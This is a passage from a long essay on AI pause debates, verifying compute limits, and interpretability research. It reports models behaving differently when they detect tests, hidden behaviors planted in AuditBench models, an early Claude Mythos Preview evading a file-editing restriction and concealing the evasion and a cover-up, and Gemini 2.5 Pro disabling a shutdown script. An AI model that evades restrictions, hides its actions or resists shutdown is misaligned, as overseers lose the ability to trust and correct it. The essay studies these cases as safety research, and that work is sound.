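A better test will come in January. Amodei has promised to extend the pretraining delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Anthropic extends the delay while a competitor overtakes it, that will be strong evidence that a careful company can put safety first. Evaluators inside the company could make such tests more convincing by recording planned training dates in advance, along with the staff and computing power devoted to safety.

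### Can governments agree on a halt and check it?

Sam Altman told OpenAI employees in September that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*). People who want a halt think an agreement could remove that worry. Skeptics reply that a rival could sign it and cheat.

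Most verification proposals rely on the large number of specialized chips needed to train a frontier model. In one proposal for counting these chips, manufacturers would report each advanced chip they sell, buyers would report where they install it, and inspectors would check a sample of sites. Since few companies can make these chips, the count could start at a small number of factories. Analysts can then convert different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many operations they can perform per second.

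Chip counting has two well-known gaps. Smugglers can move chips after the first sale, and developers can rent chips in another country. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about one million of them through foreign cloud services. Inspectors who counted only the chips inside China would miss more than a fifth of that total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a "know your customer" rule, which would make cloud companies identify who is renting their chips.

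The other main proposal is to inspect data centers, and Epoch AI's study of Horinger shows how much satellites can help. Its researchers counted and measured the cooling equipment, estimated how much heat it could remove, and worked out the electrical power from that. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips. They checked their figure of 286 megawatts for four buildings against the capacity of the local substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts).

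Large sites also take a long time to build. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was operating by June 2025. A government secretly building a site of that size would risk discovery for about 20 months before it could train anything there.

But satellite images can't show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI even had to estimate how full Horinger's racks would be from a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area. Inspectors inside the building could examine the chips and their records, but would still have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work.

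That is getting harder. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining used 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use only 7% by late 2026. Post-training, the later stage that improves a model's skills and behavior, would grow from 5% to 55%. Much of it involves running the model on practice tasks, which can look a lot like serving customers. A treaty that limited only the largest pretraining runs would leave most of this work unrestricted.

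METR's findings point to another gap. If Anthropic doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute, inspectors who only counted chips would have missed the speedup. They would also need to know which models were helping with the research, which requires someone inside the company. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

A complete shutdown of large data centers would be easier to verify than a limit on how companies use them, since heat output and power use would fall. It would also cut off services customers already rely on, so governments seem much less likely to agree to it.

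Two recent initiatives involve governments directly, but neither limits the pace of development.

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't set a single testing method or create a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

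Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A company could meet both deadlines and still train its next model as fast as it liked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. If Congress later limited the pace of development, the auditors might be able to check compliance.

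On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, proposes a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, so negotiators could try to add a limit on self-improvement, which the proposed compact lacks.

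The United States and China have taken a smaller step, toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the White House's efforts to set it up in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could help prevent misunderstandings, but reporting accidents is a much weaker commitment than admitting inspectors.

A trial would reveal more about verification than further argument. Two countries could declare a few data centers, let outside analysts estimate their capacity, and then send inspectors to check the estimates. Companies could run a harder test by asking their own engineers to hide a forbidden training run from evaluators. If the engineers usually succeeded, a treaty would need better verification tools before anyone should rely on it.

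### What should replace a race?

Häggström wants an immediate halt. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, when the only safe option was to stop the car. After reading the November essay, he decided that 85 was a fairer figure than 50.

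The metaphor is persuasive if nobody can tell where the edge is, but it leaves out competition from other developers, which is Amodei's main reason for not stopping.

Others would stop only at agreed thresholds. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger defended one version, the responsible scaling policy, in his interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Such policies require stronger safeguards as models become more capable, and a company that doesn't have the safeguards ready is supposed to wait until it does. Hubinger considered the policies sensible and criticized Conjecture, a London AI safety company, for opposing them as too weak.

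Amodei has suggested something similar for the industry. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system in which a model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. Thresholds let development continue while the risk is low, but somebody has to notice when a model crosses one. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the July models shows this can be hard even with access to internal data.

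Binding safety standards need not include a halt. The first three of Amodei's five principles for legislation require only risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, while the other two would limit speed. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of the risk assessments, but worries that companies such as xAI or Meta could satisfy the letter of such rules without taking them seriously. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had no plan for keeping the regulators themselves in line. Standards are probably the easiest of these options to pass, and therefore the most likely to leave the race much as it is.

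Armstrong and his co-authors wanted teams to merge because joint development would leave no rivals to restrain. But companies or countries that won't admit each other's inspectors are unlikely to share a laboratory, and a single project would worry anyone who fears concentrated power.

The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, show that concern about racing doesn't imply support for a pause. Five interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and some worried that the AI safety community had helped start the race by founding them. Daniel Filan compared this to people who were very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. But three interviewees thought campaigning for a pause was bad, and only one supported a pause. It is unclear from the write-up whether any of the three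 were also among the five.

Nora Belrose opposed a pause, arguing that researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models, that progress might jump when the pause ended, and that capabilities research would move to places with looser rules.

The first reason is weaker now that models are advanced enough to be worth studying, as Amodei argues. The second depends on whether data center construction stops too. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about 74% by early 2028, so if a pause stopped only training, developers would come back to much more powerful data centers. The third is a problem for any pause that governments can't verify. Ben Cottier, another interviewee, favored research into how an international watchdog could detect large training runs, but conceded that regulation could backfire by slowing careful countries and letting reckless ones get ahead.

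Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, the two sides disagree mainly about enforcement, and better inspections could bring them closer together. Mowshowitz suspects he wouldn't. In that case even perfect verification wouldn't persuade Amodei to support a pause, because he also thinks that developers can build AI safely and that its benefits are too great to put off.

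## Why interpretability won wide support

People who disagree about whether to pause AI development usually agree that someone should study the inner workings of existing models. Interpretability research doesn't require any company to give up a lead, and it could be useful whether alignment proves easy or nearly impossible. It has also produced tools that developers now use on their newest models.

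### How the tools work

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of making sense of these numbers. Concept-based methods start with a concept, such as deception, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, researchers first break the network into parts, then guess what each part does and test the guess.

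The probe is the simplest concept-based tool. It computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where *h* is an activation, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result *p* is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Researchers choose *w* and *b* using activations for which they already know the right answer.

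Suppose an activation had only three numbers (real ones have thousands) and we wanted to detect whether a model is treating a conversation as a test. The average activation is (2, 1, 0) on prompts that announce a test and (0, 1, 1) on ordinary prompts. A simple choice for *w* is the difference between them, (2, 0, −1). Setting *b* = −1.5 gives a probability of 50% to an activation halfway between the two averages. A new activation of (1.8, 0.5, 0.2) then gives 3.6 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.9, and σ(1.9) ≈ 0.87, so the probe estimates an 87% chance that the model is treating the conversation as a test.

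Activation steering uses the same kind of direction to change what the model computes. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activation, or subtract one from it, and the network continues its computation from the new activation. In our example, subtracting half of (2, 0, −1) leaves (0.8, 0.5, 0.7), and the probe's estimate falls to 35%.

That fall follows from the arithmetic alone, so the important test is whether the model's behavior also changes. A probe can detect something that only correlates with the concept, and researchers can use steering to check whether the direction affects what the model does.

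Probes and steering vectors can only find what someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to turn up concepts that nobody had in mind. Reading individual neurons doesn't work well for this, because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE takes an activation *x* and computes a list of features

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),

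where *W* and *b* are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. If the rebuilt version is *x̂*, training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*f*<sub>i</sub>.

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the λ penalty helps keep total feature use low. There are usually far more features than numbers in the activation, but only a few should be active at once.

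For example, take *x* = (3, 4) and three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could represent *x* as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the sparsity penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors the version with a single active feature. Researchers then read the texts on which that feature is most active and label the feature, for example as "fictional content".

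Labeling features doesn't make a transcript easy to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. One experiment averaged the activations over each conversation turn before training the sparse autoencoder (SAE). When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88), an ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest feature in the SAE trained on averages was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

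In circuit tracing, researchers follow a model's features from input to output by drawing a graph in which each arrow estimates how much one feature contributed to another. In the simplest case, this estimate is the earlier feature's value times the strength of the connection. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answers Austin. The graph might show a "Dallas" feature activating a "Texas" feature, which then combines with "capital" to promote "Austin". To check this, researchers can suppress "Texas" and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic builds such graphs to investigate worrying behavior in its own models.

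### Reasons to support it

The most obvious use of interpretability is auditing a model before release. A model with a hidden goal could behave well in every test and badly afterward, but an inspector who can read its activations might still notice the goal.

DeepMind's alignment researchers noted in 2022 that such a discovery wouldn't show anyone how to build a safe model but could make cooperation easier. If cooperation fails and a competitor is about to release a similar model, the audit may only change who causes the disaster. The value of an audit therefore depends on some of the same questions as the debate over racing toward AGI.

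A second use is catching deception while a model is working. Probes suit this because they reuse activations the model already computes, so running them takes very little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned probes from a diagnostic technique into safety monitors. Probes can detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text.

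Interpretability could also guide training. If a model gets a high score by cheating, its activations might reveal the cheating, and the developer could then fix the task. Some researchers would go further and lower the model's score whenever a probe detects deception. Others expect this to make the probe unreliable, since training would then reward any change that avoids detection, including deception in a form the probe can't detect.

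The remaining reason is scientific curiosity. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition (the kind used for hours on a clock) with a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. They also hope people will learn biology from systems that predict protein structures better than any human can.

These reasons appeal to very different people. Those who expect alignment to be easy can treat interpretability as quality control, while those who expect disaster may hope it produces evidence alarming enough to stop the race toward AGI. Scientists can also enjoy the work without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

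*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how broad this support is. Its authors include employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from Harvard and Tel Aviv, and Max Tegmark, whose institute now accuses Anthropic of racing recklessly. The review includes a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect each author's views, and it is fairly easy to agree that a field has interesting open problems. Still, the same people probably wouldn't write a paper together about whether Anthropic should exist.

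### A skeptic's endorsement

Even Nate Soares supported interpretability, though he approved of little else. In July 2022 he reviewed about a dozen research plans, mostly through imaginary conversations with the people behind them, and asked whether each would survive a sharp left turn. He thought most of them either did not address this problem or relied on it not arising, though he acknowledged that he was probably misunderstanding some of them.

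The imaginary conversation about interpretability is with Neel Nanda, who now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda's only line is "What if we get a lot of interpretability?" Soares replies that this would be great and gives three conditions for it to solve the hard part of alignment: tools that keep working through the sharp left turn, an AI that is easy to aim, and an understanding deep enough to aim it.

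Meeting only the first condition wouldn't be enough, because researchers could then read a bad goal perfectly but have no way to replace it. Soares gave no probabilities, but if each condition had an even chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting all three would be one in eight.

He also thought the field wasn't really trying to meet them. Researchers were aiming for easier targets, and their progress was consistent with never reaching the ambitious ones. Part of him expected the work to make AI more capable long before it was good enough to help, and Larsen had the same worry about Anthropic.

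His "full-throated" endorsement may mean little by itself, because he used the word "endorse" generously. In the same review, he endorsed attempts to get AI companies to cooperate right after saying that the chance to do so had passed in about 2015. But he also complained that most newcomers to alignment end up on research that seems doomed to him, and he named interpretability as an exception that was "getting rightful efforts". His colleague Rob Bensinger, whom the review quotes, went further and called understanding AI systems the field's big bottleneck.

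Soares wanted more attempts at the hard problem and didn't need much hope in any one of them. His support would therefore continue despite many disappointing results.

### Searching for planted behaviors

In 2022, supporters of interpretability had to argue mostly from what it might do one day. Researchers have since tested whether it helps people find problems.

In a common design called the auditing game, researchers train a model to have a secret quirk, such as a hidden objective, and then measure whether a tool helps an auditor who doesn't know the secret (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, *Would this change your answer?*, 2026). Samuel Marks and colleagues published an influential version in 2025.

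The largest recent one comes mainly from Anthropic and its fellowship program. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behavior by training on either example conversations or documents that described the behavior. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

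The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Tools that read or changed activations helped on one group of models, those that had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. In that group, the average success rate across five such tools rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, it stayed at about 34%.

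The gain of 6.7 points would be useful to an auditor if it holds up. But each tool had only 14 × 16 = 224 runs in this group, and if we treat the runs as independent, the gain is a little under twice its standard error. The researchers had also used six of those 14 models to develop their tools, which may have made the tools look better than they would on unfamiliar models.

The agent did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that doesn't use the model's internals. A helper model writes many varied openings of documents, and the target model continues them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. This result doesn't make interpretability useless, but it means that methods that use a model's internals have to be compared with cleverer ways of questioning it.

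A planted behavior may also be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools which had worked in auditing games did not help predict how a model's natural behavior would change with the prompt.

### When a model recognizes a test

The most persuasive case for interpretability so far involves a problem that nobody deliberately introduced. Developers test models in invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. If a model can detect that a scenario is a test, its good behavior there is weak evidence of how it would act in real use.

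Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model that September, describes one set of 100 scenarios meant to tempt the model into misaligned actions. The model took none, and in more than 80% of its responses it also remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

Anthropic's researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that grew most on the tests for misalignment. This suggested that training had made the model more sensitive to artificial scenarios.

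They then picked 14 directions that might represent this sensitivity. Ten were SAE features, and the other four were differences between the model's activations on pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time, at every token, and ran the tests again.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
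|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

One transcript shows why the method could matter. The model plays an assistant that has been sharing its company's techniques with students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan might expose this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. The unsteered model refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. When the researchers subtracted a direction for being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Someone who read only the original response would have had no reason to suspect that the artificial setting affected it.

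To test whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, the researchers also subtracted ten random SAE features of equal strength, and none produced a misaligned action. This is a good control for the ten chosen features but a weaker one for the four directions from prompt pairs, because those varied in strength and could have disturbed the model more. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mixed the idea of a test with ethical behavior, or that steering had worsened the model's reasoning.

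The 8–9% figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions. Most of the others produced between 1% and 5%, or nothing. The effect also depended heavily on the test. On the 100 scenarios, the best direction closed roughly three quarters of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor. On research sabotage it closed only about a tenth, so most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement there was probably genuine, unless steering failed to remove the model's awareness of the test.

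The researchers also checked whether the features predicted misalignment without steering. For each of the 100 scenarios, they took ten responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

Nanda treats this as a model of useful interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he points out that subtracting the difference between two prompts worked, even though it was an "incredibly stupid" method by the standards of a field that had hoped for near-complete understanding. He concluded from his team's research that SAEs are good for suggesting unexpected explanations, but that probes and steering do better once people know which concept they want. The Sonnet experiment used SAEs and simple prompt pairs in much this way.

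Nanda slightly oversimplifies when he says that Sonnet 4.5 seemed perfectly aligned only because it knew it was being tested. Anthropic found that its alignment had also improved for other reasons. Even under the most effective steering, it misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic still recommended making inspection of a model's internals a standard part of testing before release.

### What internal evidence has changed

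Anthropic followed its own recommendation in its *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which relies on internal evidence for several of its main findings.

In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. It found such signs in only 7 of about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions at the company. Given all the other evidence, Anthropic decided that 29% was low enough for it to trust its overall picture of the model.

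However, the measurement is shaky. It came from a tool that describes activations in words, and the tool's results matched those of a probe for the same concept only weakly. Steering an early version of the model away from the concept moderately increased misbehavior, mostly cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

Another finding came from a coding session in which an early version of Mythos Preview got around a restriction on editing files, using a trick that erased itself afterward. The model's comment in the code gave an innocent reason for the erasure, to keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model ran the cleanup. Anthropic concluded from such cases that early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear.

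Examining the model's internals was less essential for detecting a second cover-up. The model had accidentally seen the answer to its task, and anyone reading its reasoning could have caught the cover-up, because it wrote openly there that its estimate should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

Evidence from a model's internals also affected training. Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those with unusually high activity in features for deception, cheating or distress. In one episode, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. The solution was valid, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic fixed some of the problems that this monitoring found. It never used the features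 as a direct training signal, which avoids rewarding the model for evading detection.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The interpretability findings did not determine whether Anthropic released it. In June, Anthropic again used interpretability in summarizing the alignment of Mythos 5, and said the model was aware that its occasional reckless actions broke the rules. This affected how Anthropic described the model more than what it did with it.

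Claude Opus 4.7 came closer to testing whether such evidence could delay a release. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes a finding that suppressing the model's sense of being tested increased its deceptive behavior more than it did in other recent models. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Anthropic said that the finding needed more work and that the company had not fully resolved it before release. Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment assessment. The review noted that staff had put the assessment together under time pressure, and Anthropic broadly agreed.

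## The case that interpretability will not deliver

Interpretability used to meet little criticism within AI safety. Soares doubted in 2022 that it would be enough, but he endorsed the research anyway. When Charbel-Raphaël Segerie looked into the subject a year later, he found plenty of academic criticism of particular methods but little discussion of whether interpretability as a whole would reduce the risk of extinction. In August 2023 he published a long post arguing that it mostly would not.

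By 2025, people who ran interpretability teams were making some of the same points. Interpretability has now been controversial for about three years. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's entry *Reverse engineering* lists eight critiques of reverse-engineering models, though one is mostly a defense. It also estimates that 100 to 200 people work on the problem full-time.

### Segerie's objections in 2023

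Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, came to regret steering many students toward interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he went through 20 ways Nanda had suggested the research might help and disagreed with most of them.

Segerie mainly criticized the hope of auditing a model for deception. Evan Hubinger had ranked interpretability tools on a scale of eight levels, and only the top two offered some means of dealing with a deceptive model. Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

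He also borrowed Hubinger's point that an auditor may find no plot in a dangerous model's activations because the model has not formed one. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have a plan for seizing it. It might only have concluded that pleasing its overseers is a good way to gain influence, and it could still turn on people when the opportunity came.

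Segerie was just as pessimistic about "enumerative safety", the idea of listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or just that it is good at recognizing guns. And the abilities that people worry about, such as hacking, arise from many harmless features working together, so perhaps nothing on the list would look alarming.

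This objection is strong against using features as a checklist, but weaker against Anthropic's later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used features only as leads to test by steering.

Segerie thought that anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it. To catch deception, he preferred reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He expected the first AI systems capable of planning a catastrophe to do much of their planning in English. Fabien Roger, who had set out the hypotheses behind this view, gave them a 20% chance of being true, while Segerie gave them about 60%.

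He also thought interpretability was taking too many new researchers away from other work. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons attracted about three times as many participants as its other hackathons.

One commenter replied that nobody can predict the uses of a scientific breakthrough, and imagined Galileo having to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. The commenter saw interpretability as the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was reason enough to do it. Segerie answered that the same argument would excuse almost any line of research from scrutiny.

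The history of science is a good reason for some people to study neural networks without a plan, but it doesn't show whether 10 people should do so or 200. The commenter agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

A month later, Segerie debated Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on interpretability at Apollo Research, in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*. Segerie opened with his claim that auditing for deception was out of reach. When he later reviewed his arguments, he thought "out of reach" had become slightly too strong, and admitted that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had worked better than he expected. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

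### Does understanding models speed up AI?

Segerie also worried, as Larsen and Soares had in 2022, that people would use interpretability to make AI more capable before it made AI safer. Capabilities are much easier to measure than safety, so an insight that could help with either is likely to help capabilities first. Segerie thought that once interpretability became useful, researchers might not be able to publish their work safely.

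Segerie's best example was the induction head, a part of a language model that detects when a sequence is repeating and predicts that it will continue as before. Researchers who understood induction heads went on to design better architectures. His other example was the logit lens, a way of reading a model's provisional answer from its middle layers. Engineers had used a very similar method to make models run faster, but Segerie noted that their paper didn't cite the logit lens, so they may well have thought of it independently.

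Two years later, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts used induction heads to make the opposite case. In Potts (2025), *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he replied to people who dismiss interpretability because it hasn't improved AI, and he listed the architectures inspired by induction heads among its successes. He advised the field to pursue more such successes and to "diversify away from AI safety". People who oppose racing toward AGI have some reason to worry about that advice.

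In his later review, Segerie judged that his objection was probably wrong, because interpretability had not boosted capabilities much and seemed better at removing abilities than adding them. He still wouldn't have been surprised if it eventually led to a much more efficient way of training AI. The known benefits to capabilities are modest, so at present the risk is a reason to be careful about publishing certain results rather than to abandon the field.

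### Disappointment with sparse autoencoders

The next criticisms came from people who had tried to make the methods work. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping that they would make any activation readable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong.

For a long time, researchers measured progress by how accurately a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could rebuild an activation from a given number of features. Their designs improved by this measure, but they couldn't say what an improvement meant. They didn't expect a perfect reconstruction, and they didn't know how small the error had to be for the features to be trustworthy.

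The team learned more when they tried to use SAEs for practical tasks. One task was to classify texts that differed from those in the training data. Probes restricted to a few readable SAE features generally did no better at this than ordinary probes. The team had expected them to do better because an ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up patterns that fit the training examples only by accident. A probe limited to a few features should have less room to do this. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

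Another group did find SAEs better than the alternatives for detecting personal information, but SAEs performed worse when all the text was in English.

SAEs did better at finding things researchers weren't looking for. One project happened to find features that respond to people and places the model can recall facts about. Steering with those features could make the model invent an answer where it would otherwise have replied "I don't know", or give that reply to an easy question. But Nanda and colleagues cut back their SAE work because they thought the method didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it.

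DeepMind's experience was fairly typical. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and that features were vaguer than their labels. A feature labeled "God" might respond to any text that inspired awe, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, SAEs and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The title refers to a similar false finding in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

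Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features, and a researcher looks for ones that are more active when a model is lying. If a meaningless feature passes the researcher's test one time in a thousand, about 16 will pass by chance. When the researcher reads the texts that activate those 16 most strongly, a few of those features will probably seem related to dishonesty.

The remedy is to run the same analysis where there is nothing to find, and to believe the result only if the analysis does clearly better on the real model. Anthropic used a control of this kind in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, with ten random features as the comparison. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to also test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

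### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In July 2025, Nanda told Wiblin that he no longer saw a realistic path to understanding models deeply and reliably before companies deploy human-level AI. He used to think mechanistic interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium-sized one.

He was arguing against people who think interpreting a neural network is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it. Wiblin suggested this might be wrong because, even if researchers understood 90% of what happens in a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. A new model might also deceive people in a way that looks nothing like deception in older models.

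Nanda's favorite example of an overconfident interpretation was a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model's knowledge so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed deep, because the model gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But when someone mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The researchers had left the old fact in place and added a new one so strongly that it overrode unrelated facts too.

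The same mistake could be dangerous elsewhere. A developer might suppress a model's knowledge of biological weapons, believe the knowledge was gone, and release the weights. Other people could then easily undo the suppression.

Wiblin also asked whether interpretability could keep up if AI began to improve itself, since researchers would always be studying the previous model. Nanda took the worry seriously but didn't think interpretability was worse placed than other safety research. AI can speed up interpretability work too, and much of that work needs little computing power. He was more concerned that misaligned AI systems might sabotage the safety research assigned to them.

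He still wanted to continue interpretability research. He thought that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful as one of several imperfect protections. But he also thought interpretability was probably too popular compared with other kinds of alignment research, and he advised people with no particular preference to choose a more neglected area.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

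In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that over the previous year their team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and stopped treating reconstruction error as a measure of progress. They didn't claim that complete reverse-engineering was useless or that everyone else should stop pursuing it.

The team now starts with a problem that matters for making AGI go well, such as models behaving differently when they recognize a test. It then picks a "proxy task", a version of the problem it can measure in a current model. The team's leading example is Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5. More exploratory projects can start from curiosity alone, but the team tries to check after about two weeks whether they are making progress.

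Researchers should try the simplest methods first on any task, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering. They should develop something more complicated only when these fail.

The team followed this rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving math problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled a script to prevent this, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like an early case of an AI protecting itself.

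The researchers read the model's chain of thought and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over the math, it always complied. They did not need to look at its activations. Confusion might not explain every model's resistance, however, since Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

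Proxy tasks can mislead people too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that detects only thoughts like "I should lie now" in a model. It could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss all strategic deception.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda in the comments for changing course publicly when most people do so quietly. But he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems he published in 2021, and had since written a critique with Laura Hiscott, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. He thought the community had deferred too much to Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who pioneered the approach. Many readers disagreed with the comment, which surprised Hendrycks.

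A related objection is that mechanistic interpretability studies models at the wrong scale, like trying to understand a person by examining individual neurons. When Wiblin raised this, Nanda answered that cells are tiny compared with bodies, but cell biology has still given us cancer treatments. He conceded that the field had fixated on one level of description and should try others. That seems right. His analogy shows that small parts can be worth studying, but biologists also study organs and behavior.

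### Anthropic changes its priorities

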